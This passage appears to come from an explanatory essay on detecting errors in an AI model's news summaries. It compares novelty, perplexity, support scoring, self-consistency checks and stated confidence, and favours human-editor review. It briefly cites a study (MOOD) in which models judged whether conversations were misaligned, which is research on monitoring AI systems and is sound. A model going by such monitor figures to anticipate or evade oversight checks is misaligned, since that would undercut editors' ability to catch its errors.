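The most likely serious mistake is a summary that reduces the event to a smaller, familiar one, such as "Eleven banks temporarily lost access to customer records". Scores computed from the report cannot detect this mistake, because they are the same whether the summary is right or wrong. Scores computed from the summary may rate the wrong summary as less novel than the correct one. It describes a kind of event that the model has often read about, so it may have lower perplexity and lie closer to past summaries.

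A support score is better suited to this mistake because it compares the summary with the report, and a report that says no copies survived contradicts a summary that calls the loss temporary. In Ren and colleagues' test, it also beat perplexity and distance on BBC and CNN articles, the collections most like a news wire. Its τ there was 0.337, so it still put about a third of pairs in the wrong order.

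The office could also have the assistant write several summaries and check whether they agree. If the assistant understates the event in 30% of its attempts, five independent summaries will conflict 83% of the time, and an editor can see the conflict at once. The check won't catch the error if the assistant understates the event every time, because all five summaries will agree.

Asking a model how sure it is takes less computation, but the evidence from MOOD is discouraging. Feng and colleagues prompted instruction-following models to state how certain they were about whether a conversation was acceptable. Used alone, the models' stated certainty caught 10.3% of the misaligned conversations. The models were judging other conversations rather than their own answers, so a summariser's confidence in its own summary could be more or less useful.

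Selective generation would be a poor policy for the bank report even if a novelty score did rise, because the assistant would withhold the summary of the year's most important report when it could probably have written a correct one. The office should instead send an editor the alarm, the summary and the original report. It should also run the support check on every summary, because most mistakes will come from ordinary reports.
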